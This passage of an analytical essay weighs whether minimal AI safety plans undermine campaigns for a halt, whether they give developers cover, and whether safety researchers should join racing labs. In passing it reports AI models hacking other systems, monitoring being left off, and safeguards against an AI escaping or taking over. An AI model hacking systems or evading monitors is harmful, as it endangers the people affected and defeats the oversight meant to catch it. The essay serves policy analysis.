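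Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations grew as black activism became more radical in the 1960s.

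Most campaigners for an AI halt have a radical aim but use ordinary methods, such as books, open letters and draft treaties. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that these campaigners make minimal plans more popular. The studies also measure how radicals affect moderates, whereas critics fear that moderates weaken the radicals.

A study of climate policy comes closer. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking. Participants were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also support a cheap measure that would sign households up for green electricity by default. The researchers think the cheap measure gave people false hope of solving the problem without much sacrifice. Telling people how little the measure would achieve and playing down the cost of the tax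 eliminated the effect, without making people like the cheap measure any less.

The green electricity study is the best experimental evidence for the critics, because a minimal plan, like the green electricity measure, asks almost nothing of voters or governments. The study also suggests that an author who says plainly how much risk the plan leaves may prevent most of the damage to the campaign. But nobody has run the experiment for AI, and a halt would not cost voters money as obviously as a tax would. Researchers who compare people who have and haven't read a plan could also ask both groups whether they support a halt.

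### The break-even point

Suppose that the chance of a halt is *h* if nobody publishes the plan, and that publishing it lowers the chance by *d*. Call the risk of catastrophe under a halt *rh*. If there is no halt, call the risk *r0* without the plan and *rm* with it. The total risk is

without the plan: *h* × *rh* + (1 − *h*) × *r0*

with the plan: (*h* − *d*) × *rh* + (1 − *h* + *d*) × *rm*

Subtracting the former from the latter gives the change in risk:

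*d* × (*rm* − *rh*) − (1 − *h*) × (*r0* − *rm*)

The left-hand part is the harm from losing some chance of a halt, and the right-hand part is the good the plan does if there would have been no halt anyway. The plan does net harm when

*d* > (1 − *h*) × (*r0* − *rm*) / (*rm* − *rh*)

This assumes that a halt is safer than following the plan. If it isn't, losing the halt costs nothing.

The table works through two invented views, with a 10% chance of a halt in both.

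| | A moderate | A pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk with no halt and no plan (*r0*) | 45% | 97% |
| Risk with the plan (*rm*) | 30% | 95% |
| Risk under a halt (*rh*) | 10% | 20% |
| Total risk without the plan | 41.5% | 89.3% |
| Total with the plan, if a halt stays 10% likely | 28% | 87.5% |
| Total with the plan, if a halt becomes 5% likely | 29% | 91.3% |
| Total with the plan, if a halt becomes impossible | 30% | 95% |
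| Largest fall in the chance of a halt before the plan does harm | 67.5 points | 2.4 points |

For the moderate, the plan helps if it lowers the chance of a halt by less than 0.9 × 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.675, or 67.5 percentage points. That chance is only 10%, so the plan helps even if it destroys the campaign. For the pessimist, the limit is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.75 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, so a plan that lowers the chance from 10% to 7% makes things worse.

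A quicker way to check whether a plan is safe from this objection is to compare the risk with the plan and no halt to the total risk without the plan. If the risk with the plan is lower, the plan cannot do net harm. This holds on the moderate's numbers when the chance of a halt is below about 43%, and on the pessimist's when it is below about 2.6%.

A moderate and a pessimist could agree on how likely a halt is and how much a plan distracts from it, and still reach opposite conclusions about the plan. They would disagree about how much ordinary safety measures achieve when a company is in a hurry. The moderate thinks these measures cut the risk by a third, and the pessimist thinks they barely change it. Evidence about whether such measures work on AI systems that try to evade them might settle this, though arguing about tone or timing won't.

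The moderate's comfortable answer assumes that companies follow the plan, but readers see a published plan whether or not any company adopts it. If companies have only a 5% chance of adopting this one, the risk without a halt falls from 45% to just 44.25%, and the limit shrinks from 67.5 points to about 2. On these numbers, even the moderate should worry about a plan that gets a lot of public attention but is unlikely to be adopted. Sending the plan directly to the companies instead of publishing it would avoid much of the problem, but outsiders would be unable to criticise it.

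A single forum post is unlikely to lower the chance of a halt by 2 percentage points, since that would cut it by a fifth. Many plans from respected researchers might, but they would also be more likely to influence a company. An author should compare the good and harm done by one plan, or by all of them together, and not weigh the good done by all the plans against the harm done by one post.

### What the formula leaves out

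A plan could raise the chance of a halt, for example by helping a company catch an AI system doing something alarming. The fall *d* would then be negative, and the plan would reduce risk both directly and by making a halt more likely. The formula treats the future as either a halt or no halt, though a slowdown by one country is at least as likely as a full treaty. It counts only the risk of catastrophe, leaving out the benefits that a halt would delay and the abuses it might permit.

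The formula probably exaggerates what the world loses when a halt falls through, because it assigns such a world the same risk as any other without a halt. Governments that nearly agreed to a halt are probably paying attention to AI risk, and would probably regulate more strictly than governments that never considered one.

On the other hand, the formula treats the risk under a halt as fixed, so it leaves out the harm from delay. If a plan made governments start the halt two years later, the chance of a halt might stay at 10% while the risk under a halt rose from 10% to 20%. This would add only 1 percentage point to the total risk, because the extra 10 points would apply in 10% of cases. If a halt were 50% likely, it would add 5 points.

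### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signers later reached 1,171, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition stops any of them from slowing down alone.

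The signers asked for the ability to slow down, which is close to Barnett and Scher's off switch, but not for a slowdown. They don't fit neatly into Tegmark's camps because they work for companies in the race and yet want governments to be able to slow everyone down. Several heads of those companies had declined to sign the 2025 statement, but this request is much milder, so signing it doesn't show that they changed their minds.

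Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), an opinion piece in The National, summarises his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* as arguing that AI is improving faster than people's ability to understand, align and control it, so companies should deliberately slow down until safety research and independent testing catch up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally, but committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. Within two days of the essay, the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute, published its experts' assessments of the companies' new commitments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

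One weakness of voluntary pacing is that a company that holds back for a week loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so politicians who wanted to require a slowdown would have some public support.

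A halt might not need China's agreement to start. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar gap of six to seven months, but argues that Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't. These estimates are compatible, because Chinese companies could copy their way to the point where the Americans stopped but would then advance more slowly on their own. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

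Businesses may also object less than politicians expect. The piece in The National argues that most companies have barely used the AI they already have. It cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI somewhere in their work, but AI agents were still rare in almost every part of it. If that is right, a slowdown would give these companies time to catch up. But the argument applies to companies that buy AI, and those that sell it have much more to lose.

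In November, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed using perplexity to pace the industry (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. This was a useful step because an agreement needs a quantity that companies can report and outsiders can check. But perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while making its models more capable through later reinforcement learning.

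Mowshowitz also describes a dispute over "Handoverism", in which critics accuse Anthropic of intending to hand power over to AI systems. Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has no real plan. If the company had published one, its critics could have quoted the steps that worried them instead of guessing at its intentions, which would have made it easier to argue for a halt.

None of the companies has agreed to a halt. But if these events have made one more likely, minimal plans could do more harm by making it less likely again. With the moderate's numbers and a 50% chance of a halt, a plan would do net harm if it cut that chance by more than 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.375, to below 12.5%. That would still be a huge effect. But with a 5% chance that companies adopt the plan, it would do net harm if it cut the chance of a halt by more than only about 1 point.

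## Telling when a plan serves as cover for a developer

Some critics think the developers a minimal plan is meant to restrain gain the most from it. A plan serves as cover when a developer gains trust, recruits or lighter regulation because the plan exists, without doing what the plan requires. Both conditions must hold, so a plan isn't cover for a company that earns good press by following it at great expense, or for one that ignores it but gains nothing because nobody has heard of it.

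### Outsiders' plans and developers' own frameworks

The charge that a plan serves as cover is easiest to check when the developer wrote the plan, because anyone can compare the developer's promises with its conduct, although the developer can later change those promises.

Plans by outsiders such as Hobbhahn and Clymer don't bind a company, so it can't break them, but it could still benefit from them without adopting them. An official who hears that respected researchers have a plan may assume somebody is handling the problem. An engineer who worries about AI takeover may find it easier to accept a job offer from the company. A lobbyist may point to the plan as proof that the problem has a technical answer and needs no new law.

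These stories are plausible, but there seems to be no well-known case of a company quoting Hobbhahn's or Clymer's plan to fend off a regulator. Companies usually cite their own frameworks or the agreements they have signed with governments, so most of the evidence about plans serving as cover comes from those documents and from older industries.

### "Light" cigarettes

Cigarette companies began promoting low-tar brands after studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. The US Public Health Service said in 1966 that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful, and the Surgeon General's 1981 report still advised people who couldn't quit to switch to them, provided they didn't smoke more to compensate.

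The Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a machine that took one two-second puff a minute. Cigarette companies lowered the measured tar by punching tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. Smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they took bigger and more frequent puffs, or covered the holes with their fingers or lips.

A 1975 study inside Philip Morris found that Marlboro Lights smokers took in as much smoke as smokers of ordinary Marlboros. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, ruled that tobacco companies had known for decades that light cigarettes offered no clear health benefit and had sold them as safer anyway.

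Smokers believed the claim. Cigarettes with 15 milligrams of tar or less rose from 2% of American sales in 1967 to more than 80% by the late 1990s. Using a national survey from 2000, Hilary Tindle and colleagues found that people who had switched to light cigarettes for their health had about half the odds of having quit smoking. That doesn't prove the switch kept them smoking, since people who found it hardest to quit may have been the most likely to switch.

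The health data showed no benefit from low-tar cigarettes to offset this. A 2004 study by Jeffrey Harris and colleagues followed more than 900,000 American adults for six years and found that smokers of very low-tar, low-tar and medium-tar filter cigarettes died of lung cancer at about the same rate. Only smokers of unfiltered high-tar cigarettes had a higher rate. The National Cancer Institute had concluded in 2001 that the evidence showed no public health benefit from fifty years of changes in cigarette design.

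A slightly safer product can increase total harm by persuading people not to quit. Suppose 50 of 100 smokers would have quit, but the promise of a lighter cigarette keeps 15 of those 50 smoking. There are now 65 smokers instead of 50, so each would have to run about 23% less risk to keep total harm from rising. With AI, the smokers who would have quit correspond to the officials who would have acted and the engineers who would have refused the job.

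People who write minimal plans most closely resemble the health officials, who meant well and attached a condition to their advice. Cigarette advertisers repeated the reassurance and left out the condition, and a developer could do the same with a plan that says "only in dire circumstances." The comparison is also unfair, though, because light cigarettes failed to reduce risk even when people used them. Measures such as monitoring probably do reduce risk if a company carries them out, and the worry about a minimal plan is that the company won't.

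### Safetywashing and voluntary codes

When a company presents its work as safer than it is, critics call it safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared AI models' scores on popular safety benchmarks with a measure of their general ability. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models tended to score better, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. Some benchmarks did measure something separate from general ability, and Ren and colleagues recommended concentrating on those.

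Voluntary codes have a longer record. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies set up a code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were cutting their pollution more slowly than non-members. They blamed the lack of penalties, which let dirty companies join for the reputation. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the code.

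However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI code should work best for dangers that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its models, and worst for the risk it imposes on everyone else.

Outside pressure also helps. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American companies that promised to audit their own compliance with environmental law, and found that the companies were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them closely.

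There is a little evidence from AI. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made to Joe Biden's White House. On average, the companies earned just over half the available points, and 11 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scoring used public information, so it may have missed work that companies did not disclose. But those zeros are not encouraging, because if the explanation for the chemical industry is right, companies should need less persuading to guard against theft than against any other danger.

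### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by what they could do, listed safeguards for each level, and committed the company to pausing development if the safeguards were not ready in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

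Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The measures that Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk reliably low are mostly in the second group, and it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still hold back. It covers "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

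| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until it matches them |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |
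| A close race with a careless rival | No commitment to delay |

The last row is an inference from the others and describes the situation minimal plans are written for. If Anthropic went ahead in that situation partly because rivals were just as dangerous, it would still have to publish that reasoning, describe what it had done to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors.

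Anthropic's main reason, which defenders of minimal plans also give, is that if a careful developer stops and others don't, the least careful set the pace. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it wants to be ready. In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it would need later. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that called the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

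Critics think the change defeats the policy's purpose. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that making the promise to pause depend on other companies was a massive change, because the old text stated clearly when Anthropic would pause and could have included that condition. The changelog supports this reading, because in it Anthropic describes the October 2024 version as keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

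The charge that a safety plan serves as cover partly fits Anthropic. For more than two years it had a reputation as a company that would stop if it had to, and it withdrew that promise before ever having to keep it. It did carry out part of the policy. It put its third level of safeguards in place in May 2025, and it says that having to comply pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. But it also says this level came at a reasonable cost, so it kept the part of the policy that was easier to follow and dropped the part that might have made it lose the race.

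The strongest point in the company's favour is that it could have cheated more easily by keeping the pledge and defining the higher levels so loosely that it always passed. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's spirit. Announcing the retreat did some damage to its reputation and made clear to everyone else that they shouldn't count on the pause. This is a good reason to think the company wasn't hiding anything in February 2026, though it doesn't show how reliable the original promise was.

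### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that other guests at the meeting, including the heads of Microsoft and AMD, did not sign. The signers endorsed four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports.

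In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at CFIUS, the US committee that vets foreign investment, compares the text with the agreements his team used to negotiate. He objects that the companies "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, because nobody can ever show that wording to be false. He would have insisted on "will". His reading is a little too harsh, since the longer extract in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends with the signers declaring that their companies are committed to doing this. It is still hard to know what would count as failing to do so. Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, noted that the signers left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI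 Safety Pledge Mocked*. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly complains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

The companies seem to have got lighter regulation, or at least a president willing to present self-policing as enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. Amodei, who had called for a slowdown that month, told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. A signer can't control which of these descriptions an official repeats.

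It is less clear that the Accord replaced anything stricter. Trump had already dismissed calls for guardrails, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was already asking for voluntary commitments. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the companies became public the day after the signing, so the Accord did not protect them from every regulator. But *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that in June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine new models before release, and that the Accord went in the other direction.

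A newsletter essay, *Incumbent Advantage*, claims that the signers promised only what they were already doing and less than they had demanded in public. It also suggests that they could profit later if the four layers became law, a step the Accord mentions, because the big companies that had written the rules would comply easily while smaller rivals paid to catch up.

The claim that the companies gave up nothing now looks too strong. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Companies that already had all four layers would hardly have needed the deadline. The signers also said they would aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates are the first parts of the Accord that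 outsiders could see a company fail to meet.

### Whether the safety movement helped start the race

Landau-Taylor (2025) makes a broader version of the charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in the magazine Palladium. He argues that people who warned about superintelligence persuaded ambitious technologists that it was possible and enormously powerful, and so inspired, funded and staffed the companies they now fear. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event run by the organisation that became MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later helped found OpenAI. A charity run by Holden Karnofsky gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Until 2022, leaders of the effective altruism movement invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences.

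Landau-Taylor says he raised the danger of an arms race with two of the movement's leaders in 2013, and that neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it. He expects lobbying to end the same way, with the US government deciding that AI is too important to leave to companies and building it for the military.

The history is relevant to the recruiting part of the charge, because engineers who cared about safety joined companies that talked about it. But it predates every minimal plan, and it concerns warnings and money more than plans. It also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. The $30 million OpenAI received was small compared with the $1 billion Microsoft invested two years later, and several large companies were already working on the same technology. Advocates may have brought the race forward by a few years, or only changed who was in it.

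Readers also objected to his account of why people want to slow down. He assumes they are waiting for wiser governments and replies that governments are getting worse. Several readers said the extra time is for technical alignment research, which builds up even if institutions decay. Others pointed out that most AI policy groups aren't trying to pause anything, so there is no single movement whose strategy could fail.

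His forecast about government has partly come true. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in AI, but companies still build the technology. An author who expects officials to read a plan should consider that they may remember only how powerful the technology is.

### What an outside plan gives critics

Defenders of minimal plans can answer that companies would have cover even without them. If outsiders published nothing, companies could still point to their own frameworks, and critics would have only those to judge them by. An outside plan such as Hobbhahn's list gives critics a standard that the company can't change, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its own pledge by issuing a new version of its policy. After the Hugging Face breach, anybody could see that OpenAI had left monitoring off where Hobbhahn's plan called it essential.

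Even weak promises can serve this way. Wang and her colleagues could score 16 companies only because the companies had put something in writing.

A minimal plan is useful as a standard only if someone checks developers against it, and most such plans have no one assigned to do so. A low standard can also mislead. A company that did everything on Hobbhahn's list might claim to have passed, although he thinks the list is nowhere near sufficient. An author can guard against this by stating what a company that meets the plan may claim, for example that it "has taken the minimum precautions and still runs a serious risk of takeover".

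### Signs to look for

The first thing to check is whether the developer cites the plan, and to whom. Citing it in an internal engineering document suggests that staff are using it, while citing it in testimony against a bill and leaving out the author's warnings is the clearest sign of cover. A developer that never cites the plan may still get some vague benefit from it, but that would be hard to prove.

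A reader should next look at the costly parts of the plan. Some safety measures also make a product easier to sell, so adopting them is weak evidence that a developer takes safety seriously. Delays, lost sales and computing power spent on safety are better evidence. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, which probably cost it more than signing the Accord. The same week, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. A reader should weigh both, and ask whether the company would hold back again if a rival released a similar model.

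A developer that isn't using its plan as cover should also be willing to state the risk that remains. Anthropic's policy requires the company to report regularly on overall risk and to acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are as dangerous. The Accord's signers gave no estimate of the remaining risk. Officials can also compare what a company tells different audiences. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to be frank with investors, so an official who hears a more reassuring account should ask why.

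Independent outside checks are the hardest sign to fake. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial stake in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and lets them publish their criticisms. But it requires a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important details, and in February the company said none of its models had reached that point. At first Anthropic chose the reviewers in consultation with its board and the trust. Since April, the trust has been able to approve the choice and request reviews itself. Under the Accord, each company finds its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method.

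The questions to ask about any auditor are who can dismiss it, what it can see, whether it can publish without permission, and what the company must do after a bad result. The last matters most, because an audit does little to constrain a company that can release its model the day after the auditor reports that the safeguards don't work.

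## Deciding whether safety researchers should work inside racing labs

Employees see far more than outside auditors, who see only what a company agrees to show them. A minimal plan also can't be carried out without some of those employees. So a researcher who worries about AI takeover may have to decide whether to work for a company that is helping to create the danger.

### What ten worried employees could do

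The case for going inside rests largely on Shlegeris's scenario in *Ten people on the inside*, where the company gives only lip service to AI risk. He gives the ten employees the same three tasks a responsible developer would have. They could gather concrete evidence of the danger to persuade colleagues, install safeguards that make it harder for an AI system to escape, and do alignment research aimed at producing a model they would feel as comfortable as possible relying on. They have little political capital and keep their jobs because the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Shlegeris thinks they could still cut the company's risk substantially if they were really thoughtful.

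He also expects the ten to have help, because many more worried people will work outside the company than in it. If the careless company leads, careful rivals should perhaps concentrate on safety research that it can use. If several companies are level, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave public research to people elsewhere.

Commenters disputed most of these assumptions, including the 3% of computing power. If the company shared it equally among about 1,000 researchers, ten people would get 1%. One commenter, who had persuaded Shlegeris to use 3%, argued that work such as monitoring is easy to justify for other reasons. Another guessed that the ten would get 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than everyone else's, but thought even that was enough to be useful.

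A third compared the 3% with OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by 2023, spread over four years. That is about 5% of the 2023 amount each year, so 3% of the current total would exceed it once OpenAI's computing power had grown by more than two-thirds. Although OpenAI had publicly made the problem a priority, Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned in 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

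Commenters also doubted that any useful safeguard would avoid disrupting colleagues' work. The ten would have to keep asking other teams for information, and nobody wants to risk breaking a system that barely works. The most sceptical commenter made an exception for checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact. This exception matters because OpenAI had similar monitoring but didn't run it on its hacking tests.

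The company could also isolate its teams, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most dangerous project to a small trusted group. Ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably lack the political skill to overcome such measures, and one defender of the scenario agreed that some of them would need unusual hustle. The scenario is therefore fairly convincing for monitoring that takes few resources, but much less so for anything that would delay a product.

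### Why earlier safety staff left

When a reader asked whether fewer safety staff should quit in protest, Shlegeris replied that most of the people he knew who had left hadn't criticised their companies afterwards. He said they had found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. He made an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to install reasonable safeguards that one more person would add less.

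Another commenter thought only one or two people had left a leading company to protest its safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as viable. A third counted about six who had criticized OpenAI as reckless when announcing their departures. One former OpenAI employee said they had left partly because they found the leadership untrustworthy, but not because of the safety policies.

Events at OpenAI in 2024 support parts of each account. Transformer listed eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company, two of whom it had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Some gave no public reason. Leike said he had disagreed with leadership about priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he gave up equity so that he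 could criticise the company.

Researchers' reasons for leaving matter because they are evidence about what the ten could achieve. We learn little about this when a researcher leaves for a better laboratory, but when one leaves because the company won't supply what it promised, that suggests Shlegeris is too hopeful. Leike's complaint is of the second kind, but it concerns one team at one company, and that team wanted much more computing power than the ten would need.

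### Three accounts of complicity

Even if the ten researchers could lower the risk, they might still share responsibility for the company's conduct. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how far doing good inside a bad project excuses someone for joining it.

Bernard Williams described the best-known case in his contribution to *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work, and the strain is hurting his small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job would otherwise go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously.

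A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubted that he should take it at all. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and that a theory attacks George's integrity if it requires him to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that the most useful course. But he did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, a captain will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor shoots one of them. Williams thought the visitor should probably do it, though he denied that this was obvious.

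Williams's objection applies less directly to a safety researcher than to George, because she thinks her own work is good even though she thinks her employer's main project is wrong. George is more like a capabilities researcher (someone who makes AI systems more powerful) who takes the job in order to do it slowly, since both would spend their days on work they think is wrong.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) is harder on a safety researcher who joins a racing lab. Kutz holds that people are accountable for a harm their group does if they intentionally take part, however little difference their own part makes. His central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned anyway if any single crew had stayed at home, but it would be odd to say that no crew was accountable.

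On Kutz's account, whether a safety researcher takes part in a company's project depends largely on what that project is. If the company aims to build superintelligence before its rivals and as safely as it can, safety research is part of the project, and she takes part by doing it. If she is there mainly to find evidence that would stop the project, she arguably doesn't. Even if she is accountable, joining isn't necessarily wrong, because she may have a good explanation to give the public.

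Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that how much blame a contributor deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, whether she contributes knowingly and voluntarily, how much her contribution matters to the wrong, and whether she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. They also hold that a complicit act can be the right one, all things considered.

They test this on cases from humanitarian work, where Lepora had been a doctor. In one, a doctor treats a prisoner who has been tortured, knowing that the torturers may start again once the prisoner recovers. The treatment contributes to the wrong, but refusing it may abandon a patient who wants help. Another case comes from the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 Rwandan genocide, where the people who had organised the killing controlled the camps and took a share of the aid. The French section of Médecins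 Sans Frontières pulled out within months, while other sections stayed into the following year. The agencies that stayed fed killers along with refugees, although they didn't share the killers' aims.

The camps are a useful comparison because the agencies made different choices and may all have been right. The French doctors could leave in protest with less harm to the refugees because others were still treating them. Similarly, a safety researcher's resignation does less damage if capable colleagues remain, as Shlegeris's advice about small teams implies.

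### The replaceability argument

George's colleague uses what people now call the replaceability argument, which holds that refusing a job achieves nothing if somebody else will take it. William MacAskill used a version of it in a 2014 paper to defend taking a lucrative job in a morally controversial industry and giving the money away. He and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours later advised against taking seriously harmful jobs in nearly all cases.

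The argument depends on how much more a new hire would speed up the race than the person who would otherwise get the job, and that difference can change easily. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a talented engineer would bring a company's next model forward by three days, and that the person hired instead would bring it forward by two and a half. By taking the job, she speeds up the race by half a day. But if there is a 40% chance that the company would otherwise have left the post empty, the expected effect is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 days, three times as much.

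AI companies compete hard for researchers, so some posts could realistically go unfilled. A company may also hire everyone who meets its standard, in which case an additional qualified applicant doesn't take anyone else's place.

Replaceability also reduces the good a person can claim to do. Someone who says her replacement would do capabilities work just as fast must admit that a replacement might do safety work just as well. The argument for joining is strongest where the next candidate would be much worse or wouldn't exist. This is probably true of the first few safety researchers at a careless company and less true of the hundredth at a careful one.

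The replaceability argument fails for groups. Each engineer may be right that the company could replace her, but it could not quickly replace the 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* if they all left in the same month. An engineer who considers only her own job will miss the option of acting together.

### Four jobs compared

If the wrong is exposing everyone to a serious risk of takeover without their consent, Lepora and Goodin's factors give quite different results for different jobs at the same company. The judgements below are rough and depend a good deal on the particular job.

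| Job | Contribution to the danger | Must the employee share the company's aim? | How easily the company could replace them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | Usually small, larger if it lets the company move faster | No | Hard if few staff do it |
| Capabilities work | Direct | Largely, since the work is the aim | Varies, harder for the best people |
| Public relations | Indirect, large if it helps defeat regulation | In public, yes | Easily |
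| Research that outsiders can use | Small, unless it also helps rivals build more powerful systems | No | Hard, if it needs access to the company's models |

Capabilities work is the hardest to justify, because the employee directly produces what creates the risk. She could argue that a careful company needs to stay ahead, but then her whole defence depends on that company being more careful than its rivals.

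Some safety research helps a company move faster, which is how offsetting behaviour starts. A researcher can ask what the company would do differently if her project succeeded. If it would release sooner, she contributes more to the race than she may think.

Public relations staff contribute little to building AI, but their work could weaken the laws that would restrain the company. A research job can also turn into publicity work, and so move to another row of the table, without a change of title. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, told colleagues before he left OpenAI that the company had turned his research team into a propaganda arm and discouraged work critical of AI's effects.

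The fourth job looks best in theory, because research that other companies and regulators can use still helps if the employer ignores it. However, commenters on Shlegeris's post pointed out that an irresponsible developer might block publication of evidence against itself. Events at OpenAI in 2026 also suggest that staff who deal with outsiders can be vulnerable.

### A leading company that lets itself be overtaken

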